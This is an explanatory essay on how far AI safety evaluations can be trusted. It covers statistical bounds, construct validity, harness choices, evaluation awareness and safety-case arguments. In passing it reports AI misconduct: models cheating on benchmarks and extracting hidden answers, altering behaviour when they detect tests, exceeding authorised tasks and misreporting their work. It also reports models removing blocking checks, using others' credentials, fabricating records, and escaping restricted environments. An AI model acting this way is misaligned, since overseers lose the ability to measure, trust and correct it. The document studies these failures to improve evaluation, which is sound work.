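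Reliability researchers have since developed this idea into methods called conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst commits only to the prior beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose she can defend a 50 per cent probability that a system never fails. If it can fail, she assumes the failure rate that gives the lowest overall chance of failure-free use after it passes its tests. A system with a very high rate would probably have failed the tests, and one with a very low rate would rarely fail in use, so the worst rate lies in between. For 2,000 tests followed by 2,000 uses, it is about one in 2,300, and a system with that rate has a 41 per cent chance of passing every test. After a pass, the probability that the system is perfect rises to 71 per cent. An imperfect system has a 41 per cent chance of completing the next 2,000 uses without failure, so the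 overall chance of no failure is at least 83 per cent.

The same calculation gives these minimum chances after 2,000 passed tests:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | No failure in the next 2,000 uses | No failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 83% | 50.4% |
| 90% | 97% | 90.1% |

The method gives a useful guarantee without a full prior, but for a million uses that guarantee is little stronger than the analyst's initial confidence that the system is perfect. The method also suits the assistant's withholding code better than the language model, because an engineer could prove the code correct. An honest analyst would put the model's probability of perfection close to zero and get almost no guarantee from this version of the method.

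### Independent tests

All these calculations assume what O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, calls Bernoulli trials, meaning independent events with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Test prompts are often not independent. Suppose the testers wrote 20 questions and had a program reword each one 100 times. If the assistant treats all versions of a question alike, they have in effect run only 20 tests, and the upper limit is about 14 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent. In practice, the rewordings would probably make some difference, so the right limit would lie between the two.

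Running the same prompt repeatedly raises a related problem, because a language model's output is partly random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) separates two quantities that a single score can hide. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all the questions the test could have included. Testers can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by running each question more times. Generalized accuracy remains uncertain as long as the test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

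Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. One set asked about small tables of data, the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from one run to the next than they did each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. Someone with a fixed budget would therefore probably learn more by adding new questions to the table set and by repeating runs on the logic set.

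The method often gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it needs extra assumptions about the data. It would also be of little use after the assistant's perfect run, because a test without failures gives no information about which prompts are harder to refuse.

### A sample from real use

The limit of 0.15 per cent applies to the population from which the testers drew their prompts. If that population differs from the requests the assistant will receive, the limit may be wrong by any amount. Suppose that the testers wrote only in English, that 1 per cent of real harmful requests are in Hungarian, and that the assistant answers all of those. The assistant can then pass all 2,000 tests and still fail on 1 per cent of real harmful requests, nearly seven times the limit.

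Littlewood and Strigini considered it imprecise to say that software has a reliability, because the same program fails at different rates for different users. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. Generalized accuracy doesn't solve this problem either, because it covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, and real users may ask different ones.

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to these choices for people who run automated benchmarks on language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the practices into three groups: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Comments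 on the draft closed on 31 March.

### An unchanged system

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the assistant answers three of the 2,000 prompts and its developer retrains it until it answers none, the final score is the same as that of a clean first run. But it is much weaker evidence, because the developer has in effect used the test prompts as a validation set.

Retraining may also have created a fault elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit. Nobody can be confident that the system is even as reliable as before until it has run for a long time after the fix without an observed failure. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A developer who updates a model every few weeks would need either a new sample of prompts each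 time or an argument that the old result still applies.

### What an attacker does to the numbers

Butler and Finelli give the probability of at least one failure in n inputs as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The original example was a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second, but the formula works equally well for an attacker who keeps asking. Suppose the assistant answers 0.1 per cent of harmful prompts, a rate within the limit that a pass supports. It would pass the original test about 14 per cent of the time. An attacker who makes 693 independent attempts has an even chance of getting an answer, and one who makes 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance.

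To keep that last figure below 1 per cent, the assistant would need a failure rate of about two in a million, and testers would need roughly 1.5 million clean results to support such a rate. A test designed for ordinary users can therefore be far too small for a determined attacker, even if the sample is perfect.

Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because they keep the wording that nearly worked and change the rest. They also look for inputs that the testers left out. If one of them finds a prompt that works every time and posts it online, anyone who copies it can make the assistant fail every time. The average failure rate over a sample of prompts then matters much less than whether such a prompt exists and how long it takes to find. A team of skilled people trying to break the assistant may provide better evidence about that than a million more prompts from the same list, although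 if they fail, that shows only that they could not break it in the time they had.

### When a trial finds no difference

Some evaluations compare two groups instead of counting failures, and people often misread negative results from these comparisons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

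The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). On this measure, language models did not appear to help novices.

The data don't support that headline. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it. There were only nine successes in total, so one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio substantially.

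Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the work proved much harder than expected. They later calculated that, if models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would, by a standard calculation, require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

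Other results from the trial point towards some benefit. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. The 95 per cent credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, if the model is right) runs from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval also includes no effect and a slightly harmful one.

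To show that an effect is acceptably small, evaluators have to say beforehand how large an effect would be unacceptable, and then check whether the whole interval lies below that threshold. The combined estimate would pass if the threshold were a tripling of success on a typical task, but it would fail if the threshold were a doubling, even though the trial found no significant difference on its main measure. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models and more practised users may get further than their participants did in the summer of 2025.

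## Whether AI evaluations measure what their names say

The limits in the last section hold only if the 2,000 prompts measure the right thing. Suppose the assistant's developer publishes the clean run as "harmlessness: 100 per cent". Even if the sample were perfect and every grade correct, that heading could be false, because a model can refuse all those prompts without being harmless.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property in its name. Psychologists needed the idea for properties such as personality, which a tester cannot observe directly and has to infer from people's answers. AI evaluators cannot directly observe harmlessness, reasoning or alignment either.

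*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The table applies six of them to the harmlessness test.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | The harmlessness test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The test looks like a fair test of the property | Good, since every prompt is plainly harmful |
| Content | The tasks cover every important part of the property | Poor, since there are no long conversations and no prompts in Hungarian |
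| Ecological | The tasks resemble real use | Doubtful, since the testers made up the prompts |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later behaviour | Unknown until someone compares scores with misuse after release |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same property | Unknown until expert attackers try the same models |
| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow some other property | Poor, since a model that refuses everything gets full marks |

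OpenAI's release tests for the GPT-4o update also lacked content validity, because they left out sycophancy. Discriminant validity is easier to overlook. A model too weak to write a usable answer about chemistry would score 100 per cent, and so would a model that refuses to discuss chemistry at all. The testers could detect the blanket refusal by mixing in harmless chemistry questions. To detect the weakness, they would need to know what the model can do without its safety training.

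*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also includes consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the scores. If the developer rewards its staff for a high harmlessness score, they may train the model to refuse requests that use the test's wording and change nothing else.

AI researchers also tend not to define precisely what they are measuring, which social scientists do before they write any questions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels: a loose background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument, and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from the first to the third. For the assistant, the background concept is harm. A precise version might be "gives an untrained person a step towards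 a chemical weapon that a search engine would not". Anyone who had written that down would probably have removed the prompts whose answers are in an encyclopaedia.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how well language model benchmarks meet these standards, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them further to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then reviewed those by hand and kept 445.

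Of those 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined the property they aimed to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

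In 12.3 per cent of cases, the developers took all their questions from data that happened to be available, which can unintentionally bias a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A language model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

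About half of the papers (53.4 per cent) presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. This count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The review covers academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies develop and publish without peer review. It is good evidence of common practice in the field, but it doesn't show whether developers' own safety tests are better or worse. One of its eight recommendations, to examine why models fail, would help with those tests too. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the property a test is meant to measure, the test is measuring something else.

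### What the developer claims and what the testers did

A test with poor construct validity can still support a modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore start with the claim and ask what is needed to connect the evidence to it. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their framework distinguishes between a criterion, which someone can measure directly, and a construct, which is abstract. The developer could draw at least three claims from the clean run:

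- "The assistant refuses prompts of this kind." This is a criterion, and the testers measured it. They need to show that the prompts cover the kind properly and that the result holds in the setting where people will use the assistant.
- "Expert attackers would fail to break the assistant in a week." This is also a criterion, but the testers measured something else. They need evidence that scores on these prompts predict the results of expert attacks, perhaps from earlier models that went through both.
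- "The assistant is harmless." This is a construct, so they need the full range of evidence in the table, along with some theory of how harmlessness relates to things people can observe. Salaudeen and colleagues say that no explicit map of such relations exists yet for AI.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns the framework into three questions for policymakers about what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match.

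The framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective, and honest reviewers could disagree about the second claim above. But their disagreement would be about a stated inference, which is easier to resolve than a dispute over whether a benchmark is "good".

### One model, several scores

Even a narrow claim such as "the model scored 63 per cent" depends on the testers' choices. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR set the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculated the length of task it completes half the time.

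GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but also removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

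A manager who wants to hand over a day's programming should prefer the first figure, because answers obtained by cheating are no use to her. But that figure may understate what the model could have done if cheating had been impossible. The 270-hour figure partly measures skill at exploiting test software, which is real and worrying but is not what METR set out to measure. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its rivals on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

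Testers also choose the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its replies. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Even with no reasoning effort, the model scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

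OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra confirm that such settings greatly affect scores.

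ARC Prize treats one harness as a measure of how models compare under identical conditions, and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Both measures are reasonable, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people did so. They compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

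Identical conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), on attack success rates in red teaming, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If testers develop 500 attacks by experimenting on one model and then run them on that model and another, the second may look safer only because the testers didn't design the attacks for it.

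### What "Verified" meant in SWE-bench Verified

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that people checked the test questions, though someone who knows the word from engineering might expect it to refer to proofs that software meets its specification. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from a real open-source project and runs automatic tests on its repair. Some of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers for each, and kept 500.

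OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a further audit of the benchmark. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found flawed tests, or descriptions that did not match the tests, in at least 59.4 per cent of these problems. One problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

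The auditors found 82 flawed problems, which make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. They chose problems that were hard for a model, so the percentage of flawed problems in their sample doesn't apply to the other 362. If nobody could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, compared with the 80.9 per cent that the best models had reached.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem text from memory, so they had all seen at least some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled the release notes that named the parameter the tests required. A model that remembered the answer could therefore pass a problem that a competent programmer seeing it for the first time might fail.

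OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are also broken.

### Capability and propensity

A capability test is meant to show what a model can do, and a propensity test what it tends to do. A genuine success on a capability test proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves only that the testers did not get it to succeed with the tools they used. The score is therefore a lower bound on the capability, and it depends on how hard the testers tried. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but changing two settings tripled that score, so the original result was a valid lower bound but a poor estimate. If a model has memorised answers or cheated, its score may not even be a lower bound, because those successes are not genuine.

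A developer who wants to show that a model can't help anyone build a weapon needs an upper bound on its capability, and can approach one only by trying hard to elicit the dangerous behaviour and failing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests at release, describes an example. To measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training, because the ordinary model might have refused, which would have hidden what it could do.

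Effort of that kind can spoil a propensity test. If testers push a model until it breaks into a server, they learn that it can, but little about how often it would do so unasked. To measure that, they need a realistic situation where the model is free to misbehave or not. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute ran such simulations and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. This helps compare the models, but the rate in a company's real network may differ from the rate in a simulation.

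Testing an early version of a model also affects capability and propensity tests differently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of the model behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, and that it was stronger at AI research than the released one. Using the stronger version errs on the side of caution in a capability test. It would be a poor basis for a propensity test, because later training may have changed how the released model behaves.

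METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capability, which it considers a more important limit than alignment on catastrophic loss of control for current models. A model incapable of some harm won't cause it, whatever its tendencies. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and METR expects alignment to matter more. Developers will then have to rely more on propensity tests, which are especially vulnerable when a model can tell it is being tested.

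### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before acting, but this misses recognition that the model doesn't put into words. Researchers can also show the model records of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart. Or they can change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes.

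Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November. They compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with the same models' behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

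All six models in this study did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Hsu and Arnesen attribute this more to the models' guesses about the test's purpose than to their recognising that it was a test. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When the model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, the rate was 22.8 per cent, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the guesses were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

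Recent system cards point to rising evaluation awareness. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without verbalizing it. His *Gemini 4 Argon* describes awareness in Google's new model as much higher, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results.

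Two experiments from 2025 changed models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal activity associated with recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al.) describes altering models' written reasoning about whether they were in a test. Covert rule-breaking decreased when the models were aware of a test and increased when they were not. These experiments are better evidence of cause than comparing runs without changing awareness, and they support the concern that models behave better when they recognise a test.

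The statistics in the last section assumed that the assistant has one failure rate, p, which applies in the test and afterwards. Awareness can split it in two. Let p₁ be the failure rate when the model takes a request for a test, and p₀ the rate when it doesn't. If it takes a share a of test prompts and a share b of real requests for tests, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (a − b)(p₀ − p₁)

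Suppose an assistant never answers a harmful prompt that it takes for a test, and answers 1 per cent of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80 per cent of test prompts and mistakes 10 per cent of real harmful requests for tests, it will answer 0.2 per cent of the test prompts and 0.9 per cent of the real requests. If it recognises every test prompt, the test will show no failures, however many prompts the testers send. When a model behaves worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the test exaggerates the danger. If a model fails equally often whether or not it thinks it is being tested, its awareness of tests does not bias the result.

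Adding Hungarian prompts could close the gap in Hungarian, but copying real requests word for word might not stop models from recognizing a test, because the clues can lie outside the prompt. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that models can notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools even in tests built from real conversations, and that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

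The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio, treats this as part of a wider gap between testing and use. It warns that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its behaviour afterwards, and that models increasingly distinguish testing from use.

OpenAI addresses this by combining fixed tests with two other methods. The first is monitoring models during training and real use, which removes the artificial setting. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it treated the instruction as covering them. The second is giving automated auditors a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records.

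### Results that changed a decision

Evaluations still have some value. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a new training method that raises scores on several benchmarks usually also helps on new, real tasks. This is the kind of predictive evidence that the harmlessness test lacks, although it concerns progress in capability.

The best recent example for safety tests is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September after internal testing. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over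 safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

A test that labels a model "deceptive" needs construct validity as much as one that labels it "harmless". A model that leaves an action out of its report may be hiding it or may just write bad reports. OpenAI could decide without knowing which, because users can't rely on such reports in either case. It had to show only the narrower claim that the model often misreported its work, which the tests came close to measuring directly.

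Two other observations give the finding about authorisation some independent support. The UK institute found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra in its simulations, and in real training on 20 September, another OpenAI model got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot when it was supposed to be offline. The agreement is only loose because these were three different models, but it suggests that the tests were detecting something that also happens outside them. Nobody can check the prediction for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI didn't release it.

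A later model's results are harder to interpret if it also shows more awareness of being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of this awareness. The similar scores may mean that it behaves similarly, or that it behaves worse and recognises more of the tests.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring because the model did both fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported them. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

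## The argument from passed evaluations to safety

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because of two bad test results, without having a theory of what makes a model safe. A developer who wants to release a model because of good results has to argue for much more. The full argument begins with the fact that the model passed test T, and continues in five steps:

1. T measures property X.
2. X holds in use as it did on the test.
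3. A system with X and its safeguards meets specification S.
4. S, together with the environment assumptions W, yields requirement R.
5. R is enough for acceptable safety.

The conclusion is that the system is safe to deploy.

In the chemical-weapons example, suppose the logs show that the model itself refused all 2,000 test prompts, so the filter had nothing to flag. The specification so far covers only the withholding of flagged replies, so it needs a clause about how often the model refuses. Without that clause, the argument could not use the test result. R must also be restated as a rate: on average, no more than two dangerous replies reach anyone per million harmful requests.

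| Step | Claim about the assistant | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The model refused all 2,000 prompts | Evaluation |
| 1 | The prompts measure whether it refuses requests for help with chemical weapons | Evidence of construct validity |
| 2 | It refuses at least 99.85 per cent of real requests, the rate that a clean run supports | Evidence that real requests resemble the prompts and that the model treats both alike |
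| 3 | The assistant refuses at that rate and withholds every flagged reply | Evaluation for the refusals, verification for the withholding code |
| 4 | If the filter flags 999 of every 1,000 dangerous drafts, no more than two dangerous replies per million requests get out | Validation |
| 5 | That is few enough, and R covers the harms that matter | Validation, and a decision about acceptable risk |

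In step 4, a model that answers 0.15 per cent of harmful requests writes 1,500 dangerous drafts per million such requests, and a filter that misses one in 1,000 lets through an average of 1.5 of them. This assumes that the filter works as well on those 1,500 drafts as on any others. If most of the harmful requests the model answers are in Hungarian, and the filter doesn't work in Hungarian, nearly all 1,500 could get through. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn of the same problem with backup components in general. Adding a second, differently built component almost certainly makes a system more reliable, but it is very hard to show by how much, because the two may fail together.

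Engineers cannot settle step 5 alone. They can estimate that two replies per million get out, but how many are tolerable is a social and political question. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people answer it differently for different technologies and have judged deaths caused by driverless cars a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers.

Doubts about the steps also add up. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five steps should be only 59 per cent sure of them all if the doubts are independent, and 50 per cent sure in the worst case. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion in the worst case, she would need to be 99 per cent sure of every step.

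### Slips that hide a step

A developer can make passing a test count as verification by defining S as the pass mark. If S is "the assistant answers at most one of these 2,000 prompts", the score determines whether the assistant meets S, regardless of what the prompts measure or whether they resemble real requests. TAIP's rules, described earlier, allow this. W must then include the assumption that any assistant that scores well on these prompts will rarely help real users build chemical weapons. The developer has as much to prove as before, but the unproved part is now a single assumption in W.

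Another slip is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers usually test an existing model. Evaluators list the ways it could cause harm, design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds it back or reduces the risk. If it doesn't, the developer concludes that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, identify three assumptions behind this conclusion:

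- the evaluators considered every way in which the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one;
- the evaluators got the model to perform as well as it can.

The first assumption has already failed at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

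The second assumption is that an assistant must be able to do the proxy task to contribute to the real harm. This is easy to get backwards, because evaluators may choose a task on which success would be alarming, and failure on such a task isn't necessarily reassuring. For example, an assistant that can't write out a procedure from memory might still correct the mistakes in one the user already has.

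Elicitation, the third assumption, can greatly change a model's results. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

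People can also make the opposite mistake of reading "we cannot rule it out" as "the model can do it". Anthropic's hypothetical safety arguments from 2024 describe a model that has triggered the company's tests for a dangerous capability. Its developers can no longer rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, but it may still lack the capability, so a company that takes precautions at this point has not admitted that its model is dangerous.

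People also mistake a claim about the model for a claim about the whole system. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the harm occurs. For the same reason, the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A model that refused 2,000 prompts in a chat window poses a different hazard once a customer connects it to a chemical supplier's ordering system. The mistake can also make a system look worse than it is, since a model that answers dangerous questions may be harmless if the system has a good filter.

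Safety results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* notes that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on safety tests than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than a month before. Applying the older model's results to the newer one would have overstated how well it did on those tests.

Some developers' safety policies deliberately extend evaluation results to future models. According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators look for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and treat further development as safe until a model shows it. This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough for a test to detect it before the dangerous ability appears. Testing more often helps when the time between the two is short, but it can't give any warning if one improvement in training produces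 both abilities at once.

The last mistake is to conclude that a system is safe because the procedure was followed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators require a "Validity Case" justifying the particular claim that people will rely on, and warns that completing a documentation checklist doesn't do this. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes typical but egregious. One faulty sensor could make the aircraft's MCAS software push the nose down, and the safety analysis had not dealt with how likely or how dangerous that fault was.

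OpenAI's return to training in October 2026 is a less dramatic case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The procedure was sensible and surely made the environments more secure. But an outsider can't judge how many flaws remain from the fact that the company fixed every flaw it found, unless she also knows how good the search was.

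### Why a failed test can prove more than a passed one

If a tester asks the complete assistant for help with a chemical weapon and receives instructions that would work, the assistant has failed the original requirement that nobody receives such help. The tester doesn't have to show that her prompt was typical or that the filter's code was faulty, because one case is enough to refute a claim about every reply. A developer who wants to establish safety needs all five steps.

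Failed tests don't always establish danger, however. The model's instructions may be wrong or already widely published. If the tester used the model without its filter, the test shows what the model can do, but the complete assistant might have blocked the reply. If R is a maximum rate of bad replies, a single bad reply may not exceed it. A failed test establishes danger when the harm itself occurs in the test, or something so close to it that little argument is needed to connect the two.

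Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and use a test that never gives false alarms. If the model does the dangerous task, the probability rises to 100 per cent. If it doesn't, the new probability depends on how often the test would have detected the ability:

| Chance that the test detects a real ability | Probability of the ability after a clean result |
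|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 19.2% |

A clean result on a good test is therefore strong evidence, but the result doesn't show that the test was good. The evaluators have to justify the detection rate separately, for example by hiding a known ability in a similar model and checking whether their methods find it.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability within the current paradigm, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything a model can do. This is right if an upper bound has to be certain, but a clean result can still be good evidence. They themselves make an exception for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better at eliciting dangerous behaviour than the people who might misuse the model.

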